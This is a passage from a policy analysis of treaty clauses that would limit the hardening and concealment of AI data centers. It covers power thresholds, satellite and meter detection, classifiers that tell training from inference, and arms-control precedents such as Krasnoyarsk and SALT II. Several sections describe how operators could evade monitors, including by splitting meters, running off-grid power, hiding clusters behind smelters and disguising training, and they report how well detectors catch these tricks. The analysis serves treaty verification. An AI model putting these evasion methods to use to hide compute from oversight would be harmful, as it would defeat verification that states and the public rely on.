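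| Annual gain in computing per watt | Capacity under a fixed 10 MW threshold after three years | Threshold needed to keep the original capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 34 percent | 2.4 times the original | 4.2 MW |
| 40 percent | 2.7 times | 3.6 MW |
| 43 percent | 2.9 times | 3.4 MW |

A single site can change faster than the trend when its operator adds or replaces chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data center in Nebraska with 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power in September 2026. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Its computing capacity would grow 4.5-fold and its power by two thirds, but a 400 MW threshold would still not cover it.

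This drift is partly useful, because the computing threshold for a hardening limit should probably rise over time anyway, and a fixed number of megawatts raises it without any negotiation. Over three years, the permitted computing capacity would rise almost threefold, while the largest site would grow 35-fold on its present trend, so the threshold would still become stricter relative to the largest sites.

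Under a fixed power threshold, chip designers would control how fast the permitted computing capacity grew. A new generation of chips might double the capacity of every exempt bunker within a year. To hold the permitted capacity constant, the parties would soon need to lower the threshold to about 4 MW, which is below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

### How many ordinary sites a power threshold would cover

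A threshold of 10 MW would cover many sites that have nothing to do with frontier AI. In a 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70 percent confidence that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide were above 10 MW. They thought this was probably an undercount, because their data missed Chinese facilities and data centers that companies run for themselves. The total has almost certainly risen since. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centers' electricity demand grew 17 percent that year.

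According to the IEA, a traditional data center uses between 10 and 25 MW, while the largest AI sites can exceed 100 MW. A 10 MW threshold is therefore at the bottom of the range for traditional data centers, so it could easily cover a bank's site.

AI's share of data center electricity has grown, but probably not to a majority. Enlit World, an energy news outlet, reports the IEA's finding that demand from AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for all data centers. If demand from other data centers did not fall, AI-focused sites used at most 34 percent of the total in 2024 (0.17 / 0.50) and at most 44 percent in 2025 (0.34 × 1.50 / 1.17). If AI's share in 2024 was 20 percent, the maximum under the older estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart, it would have grown to about 26 percent in 2025. Since AI sites tend to be larger than others, they must make up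 a smaller share of buildings than of electricity.

Raising the threshold to 100 MW would exclude most ordinary data centers and leave a manageable number of AI sites. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the five largest manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other overhead. Those chips could have filled at most 300 sites of 100 MW each, and the real number was much lower because many of the chips were in smaller sites. A 100 MW site could run about 49,000 H100s, at about 2 kW per chip including overhead.

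A threshold based on power alone would also cover facilities other than AI data centers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories can draw as much power. A treaty would have to limit the rule to sites with AI chips, and someone would then have to check which sites have them.

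### Power thresholds already in law

Several governments already classify data centers by power, though for purposes unrelated to hardening. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report energy use every year if their installed IT load is at least 500 kilowatts. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 used a threshold of 300 kilowatts for the grid connection, not counting redundant supply. Thresholds this low make sense for energy statistics, where the only burden is paperwork. At the IT load per H100 calculated above, 500 kilowatts would support about 340 H100s.

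The EU directive exempts data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection. Governments often insist on such exemptions in domestic law, but the same exemption in a treaty limit on hardening would let a state exclude its most important training site by calling it a defense facility.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed security duties for data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if a company runs the site solely for itself. The higher threshold is reasonable in a law meant to protect customers, because fewer businesses suffer when a company's private data center fails. A hardening limit would need almost the reverse, because a building where one AI developer uses every chip is a more plausible training site than one that rents small spaces to hundreds of tenants.

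The White House permitting order is the nearest in scale and applies to AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power. It uses planned demand because its purpose is to speed up construction. None of these laws would give a rival state the operators' reports, so a treaty that relied on the reports would have to provide for sharing them.

### What outsiders can detect at each size

The size at which a data center becomes recognizable from above depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes of facility that nobody has tried to hide:

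| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Where similar cooling is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings of all kinds |

The 10,000-chip facility would fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building would look odd. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

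The experimental evidence is limited. The image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 found every site above 10 MW but missed sites of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, one of them a small university cluster. Four misses are too few to tell where between 3.2 and 10 MW the method starts to work. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

Finding a data center somewhere in a country is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, says that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity. An intelligence agency that ran a classifier over all of China would have to investigate every factory the classifier wrongly flagged, and it couldn't work out how many there would be from a high detection rate.

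Electricity records could help narrow the search for hidden data centers. A data center draws power steadily day and night, while demand at most commercial buildings falls after closing time. Koopmanschap and Barten regard images and power records as independent evidence, so a site's power use might still reveal it even if it is disguised as a warehouse. But the records belong to utilities in the suspected country, which would have to cooperate. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also need permission to fly over the site.

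Other detection methods have narrower uses. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network, where outsiders cannot observe it. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, even underground, but only from close by. They can therefore confirm a suspicion about a site but not search a region. A state can also dampen the vibrations.

Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable, even for sites well above 10,000 H100-equivalents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to six other methods, including whistleblowers, interviews with staff and monitoring devices attached to chips. The paper covers clusters of thousands of chips, so its caution applies at the sizes where satellites work best.

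### Whether coverage should stop where detection does

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which MIRI's drafters cite as a precedent, began as an attempt by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom to ban all nuclear tests. They could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow when seismometers detected a tremor that might be an underground explosion. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

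The precedent supports a threshold of no less than about 10 MW for data centers. If the treaty covered smaller sites, an honest state would give up protection at thousands of them without knowing whether its rival had done the same. Neither side could settle its suspicions, and these would damage an agreement meant mainly to reassure both.

The test ban also shows a weakness of this approach, because the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and continued for almost three decades. Under a hardening limit, a state could likewise move its chips into many sites below the threshold and fortify each of them. A rule that counts linked sites together, as in the twenty-site example, would formally close this gap, but the small sites would still be hard to find.

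The 1963 treaty exempted underground tests, but a treaty against hardening and concealment cannot exempt buried or hidden sites, because those are what it forbids. If the treaty covered only sites that could be detected, a state that successfully hid a 200 MW training site would have broken no rule. The clause should therefore set its threshold at the power draw at which a rival can find an unconcealed site, and apply the same threshold to concealed sites. A rival might not catch every violation, but if a defector or a leaked document revealed a hidden site above the threshold, the discovery would prove a breach.

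The parties could lower the power threshold later if detection improved. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after they had negotiated better ways to measure explosions. The parties to a data center treaty might have to change their threshold faster than that because chips improve so quickly.

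### Ways around the meter

An operator can split its electricity accounts as easily as it can split its chips. The example site, with a peak draw of 203 MW, could register as three customers, each with its own meter and a draw of about 68 MW, which is below a 100 MW threshold. The rule for adding up buildings and linked sites has to apply to their meters too, regardless of who holds the accounts.

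A facility that generates its own power can avoid any threshold set on its grid connection. Private generation is already common among commercial AI companies, so it would not look suspicious. The IEA reports that slow grid connections have led developers, mostly in the United States, to plan many projects with their own gas-fired power, although most are at an early stage. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) notes that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. At that speed, a state could build an off-grid site of the same size between two annual reports.

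Turbines leave evidence of their own. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers, who found that nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods after xAI installed turbines at its nearby Colossus 1 site. The IEA tracks on-site gas projects by satellite. A small nuclear reactor would give off no such exhaust, and its heat could be hard to detect if the state released it underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that depth and dispersion both weaken the thermal signal at the surface.

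Sharing a connection is the hardest of these methods to detect from consumption data. Suppose a smelter draws 500 MW around the clock and its owner adds a 50 MW data center behind the same meter. Total consumption rises by a tenth, which a busy year for the smelter could also explain. At a cryptocurrency mine, the total need not change, because the owner can switch off 50 MW of mining machines as the AI chips arrive. Miners also make such conversions for commercial reasons. Core Scientific, an American bitcoin miner, has converted its site in Denton, Texas, to host AI chips for CoreWeave.

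A separate meter for the computing equipment would solve the problem at a declared site. Baker and colleagues propose a similar system, in which sensors inside a data center record power use and other physical signals so that inspectors can check the total against the operator's declared work. The sensors could be added to existing chips, but inspectors would need secure enclosures and probably their own trusted computers to analyze the readings, and some technical problems remain unsolved. A hardening limit requires much less, because the meter only has to show whether the IT load exceeds the threshold. However, an operator who hides part of a cluster behind a smelter's power supply would not volunteer to install a meter.

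## Relying on declared purpose

Thresholds on computing capacity and power draw cover any site big enough to train a frontier model, even if it is used mostly to answer customers' questions. A clause based on purpose would exempt such sites. Each state would declare what its large facilities are for, and the limit on hardening and concealment would apply only to those with a strategic purpose.

A test based on declared purpose fits the reasoning behind the limit better than a chip count does. Hendrycks and colleagues direct the threat of sabotage at "destabilizing AI projects", a phrase that refers to what a project could do to other states rather than to its size. A purpose test would also stay current as chips improve, and it could cover a dangerous project too small to meet any sensible chip threshold.

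A state could declare a site's workload, meaning whether its chips train models or serve customers. It could declare the user, such as the armed forces, a civilian ministry or a private company. Or it could declare its intent, for example by promising never to use the site to seek dominance over other states. The choice can determine whether the limit covers a site. If a private company trains a frontier model to sell to businesses, a workload test covers its site, a user test exempts it, and the result of an intent test depends on whether rival states believe the state's promise.

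### Why inference can be strategic

An operator can switch chips from one workload to the other within hours, and a company might do this every night, when fewer customers are asking questions. This complicates checking workload, which otherwise looks like the easiest of these criteria to check because it concerns what machines do and not who owns them or why.

Switching a facility from its declared purpose undermines a limit on hardening more than it undermines a cap on training, because an operator can stop a forbidden training run but cannot quickly dig up a buried site. With perfect monitoring, a rival would learn at once that training had begun, but the site would already be beyond its reach.

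Training also involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that working out the adjustments takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forward, so training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, note that chips often read text three to five times as fast as they generate it.

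Those two figures give a rough estimate of how much chip time goes to inference. If reading a token takes one unit of chip time, training on it takes about three and generating it takes three to five. A developer who trained once on every generated token would use 50 to 63 percent of the chip time for inference. One who discarded half of the generated tokens would use 67 to 77 percent. If a separate site generated the tokens, its operator could truthfully declare that the site did only inference, even though it did much of the work of building a new model.

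AI systems that do AI research run as inference too. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, people still supervised the work, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures. Even a much lower share would be a problem for a workload test, because the test would exempt the automated researchers that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most.

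Scher and Thiergart's report concentrates on training runs, but they accept that future agreements may have to focus on inference. A drafter could exempt only inference for outside customers, but inspectors would then need to know who sent each request and why. Those customers include other AI companies, some of which use rented models for their own research.

### Telling training from inference

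If the parties still wanted to exempt sites that only serve customers, inspectors would have to check that those sites were not training models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggested that cloud companies could ask customers to declare their workloads and use the declarations as a reference point. It cited research on classifiers, programs that sort technical readings into categories, which could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. That research did not test customers who were trying to deceive anyone, but four studies from 2026 included operators who disguised their training.

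Training draws power in a recognizable cycle, because the chips calculate and then exchange results, and power falls during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the cycle at about one second for a large run. Inference is less regular, because requests arrive at random and the system keeps regrouping them.

Rahman and Tajdari tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, memory use and power. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises for training and then retrained their classifier to recognize them. By the end, it caught every disguise it had been trained on but was less reliable against new ones. The hardest to catch were those of an imagined operator who had obtained and studied an earlier version of the classifier. The results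 also depend on accurate readings, and ensuring those would require tamper-resistant hardware that operators do not yet have.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that weakness by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads for five seconds at a time, then tested four disguises, each of which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

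The monitor in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) learned how one H200 GPU behaves during its declared work and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of training workloads. On the test day, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within three seconds.

| Study | What it measured | Equipment | Overall result | Hardest disguise |
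|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | Nine chip types, up to eight chips together | 98.2% classified correctly | 43 to 87% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the chip's power cables | One chip | 97% classified correctly | 48 to 88% caught, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current in the chip's power cables | One chip | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% caught, but the disguises did not adapt to the monitor |
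| Kimpson and colleagues | Power supply of a whole site | Simulation | At least 96% of undisguised training caught | At least 27% of five-minute samples and 87% of day-long runs caught |

The high scores come from small experiments. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a trillion-parameter model. Larger training runs may be easier to detect, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips, partly because the chips exchanged data in distinctive patterns. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would intercept this internal traffic and compare it with the declared work, but they list both the devices and the analysis as unsolved problems.

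Kimpson's approach suits a treaty built on declarations because an alarm means that a chip did something its operator had not declared, and the inspector does not have to prove that this was training. But the monitor depends on recordings of honest work. If the recordings leave out a kind of declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which at least reveal the mistake. It can fail to raise an alarm for hidden training if the recordings were contaminated with training. A cloud company would also have to record every kind of work it declares, and Kimpson did not test how this burden grows when an operator serves many models.

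A meter on a site's main power supply would be much less intrusive than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues set theirs to raise a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute samples. An honest site would then set it off about three times a day (288 samples × 0.01), so the team combined each day's samples into one verdict, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. The most effective disguise made an operator use 93 percent more computation to train an equally good small model. Scher and Thiergart thought a determined state could easily tolerate a 30 percent penalty, and some states might accept this larger one for a project they considered decisive.

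The team had no measurements from a real site with many chips, so the power data came from a mathematical model. Some lawful work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, also uses power in a pattern similar to training. A commercial operator could therefore face an investigation without having trained anything.

### How much work a site could hide

An inspector may be less interested in what kind of work a site did than in how much of it the operator left out of the declaration. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) start from a simple equation for a chip's power:

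P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power used for everything else. The inspector measures only the total power, P. Because r depends on settings that the operator controls, the same reading can come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

The team measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, inspectors could not use a power reading to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The 116 percent figure is a cautious upper limit, but an operator could hide at least 41 percent with a schedule designed to evade the meter. When inspectors could re-run the declared work, and with the other information and restrictions the team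 considered, the upper limit fell to 5.9 percent.

If the same percentages applied to 100,000 H100s running for thirty days, the site could hide about 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 41 percent, which is above the reporting threshold for models in Executive Order 14110. At 5.9 percent, it could still hide about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Power readings alone are therefore weak evidence for a declaration that a large site trains nothing, but re-running some of the work makes them far more useful.

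Re-running inference can produce different outputs, because chips round numbers differently depending on how they group requests. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times, produced 80 different answers. In their method, the operator and the inspector share the random numbers used to choose each token, and over 98 percent of the tokens then match. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, used detailed information about the original run to reproduce outputs exactly, even on a different type of Nvidia chip.

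Training has no single correct result for an inspector to check against. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs with different random starting points produce different but equally valid models. An inspector can still repeat a short stretch of training from a saved copy of the model and get nearly the same numbers.

A successful re-run shows that the declared work could have produced the declared result, but the site may also have done other work. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that each data center keep a register of what its chips do. Inspectors would re-run a sample of the registered work in a facility that both states trust, then check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a violation. Building that facility would be difficult because the declared work may include military secrets or customers' private data.

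All these methods apply to sites that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task, and better classifiers do little to help with that search. At a known site, the evidence supports using a workload declaration to check what the operator is doing now, but it does not justify letting the operator build a bunker that will outlast the declaration.

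### Military, state and private users

A clause based on who uses a site would cover sites that work for the armed forces or other parts of the state, and exempt private ones. Contracts and budgets provide some evidence of who uses a site. But armed forces buy computing from companies that also serve private customers. In December 2022, the US Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for cloud work worth up to $9 billion. In July 2025, it announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

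If any military use were enough, such contracts could bring a large share of American commercial data centers under the limit. If the clause required exclusive military use, it might cover none of the sites where American companies train their leading models. Cloud companies run some classified work in separate data centers built for the government, and a user test could identify those. But a company can train a model at a commercial site and then copy it to a classified one, so the test would cover the classified site but not the one where the model was trained.

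A percentage threshold would help only a little. If the clause covered sites where government work took up more than 20 percent of the chip time, a site could move in and out of coverage from month to month without any change to its walls. The rival would also need to see classified contracts to verify the share.

State-linked companies cause a different problem, because governments disagree about which companies are private. The Defense Department added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and Tencent called this a mistake. Under a user test, whether Tencent could keep a data center inside a hill would depend on how that dispute was resolved. China could reply that American AI companies with defense contracts are no more private than Tencent. The Russian state owns a majority of Sberbank, which serves millions of ordinary customers, so a rule based on ownership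 would cover the bank's payment systems as well as any AI training it does.

The user can also change while the building stays the same, as happened with a Soviet radar in the 1980s.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty exempted some radars based on their purpose, and an AI clause might contain a similar exemption. A large radar that warns of incoming missiles may also help defend against them, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. An agreed statement attached to the treaty restricted other powerful radars but exempted those used to track objects in space.

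*A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) recounts that in 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of a gross violation of the treaty over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Soviet officials said that the radar was for tracking objects in space. But according to Gertz's *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, a secret American report of 1984 found that the radar could not track space launches and that it closed the last gap in Soviet warning of a missile attack. The Soviet Union let American visitors tour the site in 1987, and the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* afterward described the radar as the wrong kind for tracking satellites, with too little power.

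By then, at least one Soviet official had privately conceded the breach. In a December 1986 note published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced the country's interior. He mentioned the space-tracking explanation and the Americans' refusal to accept it, but he based his conclusion only on the antenna's direction.

The Soviet government kept looking for a civilian use for the radar. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze proposes an international space center, with visits by experts from both countries. Moscow later transferred the radar to the Soviet Academy of Sciences without moving it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* reports that Washington still demanded its complete destruction, arguing that the treaty allowed such radars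 only on the periphery.

The United States also said in August 1988 that it could not conclude any agreement on strategic or space weapons while the radar existed, in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988). In October 1989, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The government had decided to dismantle it.

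The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Shevardnadze also implied the military had misled civilian leaders about the radar's purpose. If so, some of the officials who repeated the declaration may have believed it. Similarly, a foreign ministry might sincerely describe an AI site as commercial because the agency running it had told the ministry nothing else.

The dispute lasted six years, and it ended because the treaty contained a rule about location and direction that satellites could check. If the treaty had regulated radars only by purpose, the Soviet Union could have kept calling this one a space tracker, and the argument would have depended on technical judgments about its power and frequency. An exemption for AI sites that serve customers would likewise need a physical condition that other parties could check.

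### The Backfire bomber

In another dispute over purpose, SALT II left the Soviet Tu-22M bomber, known in the West as the Backfire, outside its main limits. The treaty counted heavy bombers, which could reach the other country, and named the existing types, but did not include the Tu-22M among them. American critics argued that the aircraft could reach the United States on a one-way flight or by refueling in the air. The Soviet Union said it was a medium-range bomber for use nearer home.

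At the Vienna summit in June 1979, Leonid Brezhnev gave Jimmy Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union did not intend to give the Backfire intercontinental range, by refueling or any other means, and would not increase production. Brezhnev confirmed that the rate would not exceed 30 aircraft a year. Carter replied that the United States regarded these commitments as essential to its obligations under the treaty.

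This settled the negotiation but left the two governments disagreeing about how far the aircraft could fly. They could accept that disagreement because the statement combined a promise about intent with a limit on numbers. Satellites could not show how Soviet commanders planned to use the bomber in a war, but American intelligence could estimate how many were built. With only 30 more each year, a broken promise about range would have done limited damage.

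The number also gave later officials something specific to check. In December 1985, the Reagan administration reported evidence that production had been slightly above 30 a year until 1984 and slightly below it since, though it acknowledged ambiguities in the data. The two governments used the same method when they signed START I in 1991. The Soviet Union again gave an assurance about the Backfire's range, along with ceilings of 300 for the air force and 200 for the navy.

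A promise not to use a data center for strategic purposes would be as hard to check as Brezhnev's statement of intent. A promise to keep its IT load below 150 MW, or to add no more than 20,000 chips a year, would resemble the production limit. The rival could tolerate some doubt about the operator's plans if the limits kept the site from becoming decisive. A limit on the number of chips would also have to cap computing capacity, since operators can replace old chips with faster ones.

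### Making a false declaration costly

A declaration is most useful when the treaty has already decided coverage on other grounds. The clause could cover every site above a threshold unless the state applied for an exemption and declared the facts that justified it. A state would then gain nothing by staying silent, and failing to declare a large site would be a violation whatever the site's purpose.

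The declaration should state facts that an inspector could check. For an exempt commercial site, these might include the number and type of chips, the share of chip time spent on training, the share used for the operator's own AI research, and any government customers. A promise that the site is "for peaceful purposes" would add little. The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies on purpose, but supports it with inspections and declarations of quantities. For AI, limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips could physically enforce a declaration that a site only serves customers.

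Precise declarations make violations easier to prove. If a state declares that a site does no training and inspectors find a training run, they only have to show that the declaration was false, not that the model was dangerous or that the government wanted dominance. Honest mistakes will also happen, so Kimpson compares an alarm from his monitor to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation. A treaty would need a short deadline for that investigation, since a large cluster could finish a frontier run in about a month.

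If a state lies about a site's purpose, the penalty has to deal with the building as well as the false declaration. Ending the exemption would place the site under the hardening limit, but the state might need years to remove a roof or abandon a tunnel. A State Department memo on Krasnoyarsk describes a discussion about having experts list the equipment and structures there, so that the Soviet Union could dismantle whatever was incompatible with the ABM Treaty and leave the rest. A similar remedy for a buried data center would be to remove the AI chips and let the owner keep the tunnel for ordinary servers. Crews could do that in weeks, and inspectors could count the chips as they came out.

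A state that lied because it wanted a protected training site would probably refuse to remove the chips. The treaty could then let the other side harden an equal amount of capacity, which would at least prevent a lasting advantage. But the other side would need years to build its protected site, and until then only the violator would have one. A declaration of purpose should therefore never be enough to permit heavy protection at a site large enough to matter. It could justify lighter measures that a state can reverse quickly if the declaration proves false, such as screens around generators or secrecy about customers.

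## Using visible design features and physical separation

A rival can learn something about a data center's building and the machines inside, even though it cannot see what the state plans to do with them. A coverage clause could therefore define strategic sites by what their design allows them to do. Two Cold War treaties defined bombers and radars in this way. A more recent proposal would wire some AI sites so that they could serve customers but not train large models.

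### How SALT II told bombers from tankers

SALT II limited heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union also flew versions of its bombers as tankers and submarine hunters. The treaty text, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), counts every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it has "functionally related observable differences" indicating that it cannot do a heavy bomber's job. The other side must be able to verify those differences by national technical means.

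To pass the test, a feature must be visible to satellites and must limit the aircraft's ability to bomb. A stripe on the tail is visible, but the aircraft could still carry bombs. Cutting the wires that release the bombs would temporarily stop it from dropping them, but no satellite could confirm that. A fuselage without bomb bay doors would meet both conditions.

Where the distinction mattered less, the treaty accepted any externally observable difference. This was enough to distinguish a B-52 that carried long-range cruise missiles from one that did not, since both counted as heavy bombers anyway. The negotiators also made rules for specific aircraft. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 Myasishchev tankers functional differences from bombers within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force. The Tu-142, an anti-submarine aircraft, was exempt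 in its existing configuration, and the two sides agreed that this set no precedent for classifying future aircraft.

If an AI treaty copied this rule, it would cover every data center above a size threshold unless the owner had built in a visible feature that kept the site from training a frontier model. The owner would have to show that the site was different, and a site that looked like a training site would count as one. SALT II similarly counted all missile launchers in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as launchers of multiple-warhead missiles.

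By 1991 the two governments had added inspections to distant observation. The *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* required each side to exhibit bombers so that foreign inspectors could confirm their distinguishing features. Each side could also ask the other, up to seven times a year, to display bombers or mobile launchers in the open. The display had to start within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it. A data center operator could accept a similar duty. It could keep its anti-drone nets up for most of the year but take them down on request for at least six hours so that satellites could photograph the cooling equipment.

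### The radar measure in the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty's negotiators needed to restrict radars that could guide interceptors without banning every large radar. Their *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) define a radar's "potential" by a formula:

potential = mean emitted power in watts × antenna area in square meters

Outside a few permitted locations and uses, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, with a potential above three million. Potential is the emitted power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square meters, so a radar that emits 30 kilowatts through a 100-square-meter antenna is exactly at the limit, as is one that emits 10 kilowatts through 300 square meters. A builder therefore could not evade the limit by shrinking the antenna and raising the power to compensate.

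The treaty let each side keep two large radars at a site defending missile silos. The number came from the smaller one, which the parties agreed to treat as having a potential of three million. They could then compare other radars with it. An AI treaty could likewise assign a score to a known data center, which would avoid some of the argument over number formats and utilization.

The limit had exceptions for space tracking, which the Soviet Union claimed at Krasnoyarsk, and for radars that served as national technical means, so a clear physical measure did not prevent a dispute about purpose. A later exception was tighter. In 1978 the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* excluded radars used only as test instruments from one of the treaty's definitions. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim 1978) recorded the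 understanding that instrument radars above three million watt-square meters could stand only at ABM test ranges. Satellite images can show where a radar stands, so this exception did not depend on trusting the operator's explanation.

The 1972 document also contains a near precedent for the hardening limit. In July 1970 the American delegation pointed out that Soviet Hen House early-warning radars could track warheads at great distances and so could play a role in missile defense. It warned that the United States would regard any increase in the surface-to-air missiles defending these radars as inconsistent with an agreement. The statement was unilateral, so it did not bind the Soviet Union. But it shows a government objecting to the protection of a facility because of what the facility could do, whatever its declared purpose.

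### Which features mark a training site

No public survey appears to compare the designs of training and inference sites. The judgments below therefore rest on how the equipment works.

| Feature | Does it track training ability? | How could a rival check it? | Do new inference sites share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High chip density | Weakly | Inspection, or a rough estimate from power and floor area | Yes |
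| Liquid cooling | Weakly | Inspection, since the pipes that reach the chips are indoors | Yes |
| Fast network across the whole site | Strongly, with conventional training | Inspection | Often, though serving customers requires it only within small groups of chips |
| High-capacity links between campuses | Moderately | Inspection or network records | Partly, because cloud companies copy data between sites |
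| Few backup generators | Weakly | Satellite images | Sometimes, if the company can send requests elsewhere |
| One tenant | Weakly | Contracts and inspection | Yes, if an AI developer serves its own customers |

Dense racks tend to use liquid cooling because air alone cannot easily remove their heat. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, puts 72 chips in one rack. The short distances let the chips exchange data quickly, which helps with both training and inference on large models. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each occupies two terabytes, so it takes 25 H100s just to hold it, and those chips must exchange data for every token they produce. Companies therefore have good reason to buy the same racks for training and inference.

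Neither feature passes the SALT II test, because a site can lack either one and still train AI models. Nvidia sells air-cooled H100 servers, and developers have trained leading models on air-cooled chips. If the treaty exempted air-cooled sites, a state could train models in a bunker by making it larger and installing bigger fans.

Backup generators are the easiest of the six features to see, but they would make the worst criterion. A site built only for training may have fewer generators than a bank's data center, because training can tolerate interruptions. If the clause treated having few generators as a sign of training, a state could remove its site from coverage by buying more. The extra generators would also protect the site against an attack on its power supply.

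A government could easily manipulate the number of tenants by leasing parts of its own site to companies it controls. Data links between campuses matter more because they determine whether several sites can train a model together, but a cloud company could also use a high-capacity link for backups.

The remaining design feature is the network inside the site. Conventional training needs fast links among all the chips, while a chip serving customers needs to exchange data only with the chips that hold the same copy of the model. A site without fast links between small groups of chips is therefore poor at conventional training. This is the only functional difference of the kind SALT II required, but it is not visible by satellite.

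The radar formula works because power and antenna area together largely determine how well a radar can search the sky. No comparable formula relates a site's computing capacity and bandwidth to its training ability. A drafter could still multiply computing capacity by the bandwidth each chip has to chips outside its group, which would separate a well-connected training cluster from an inference site of the same size. But a new training method could change how capacity and bandwidth relate to training ability within a year, and a site with almost no bandwidth between groups would score close to zero however many chips it held.

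### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

Operators could deliberately create the missing difference. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips within each group would keep their fast links to one another, but the group's connection to the outside would carry only enough data for text inference.

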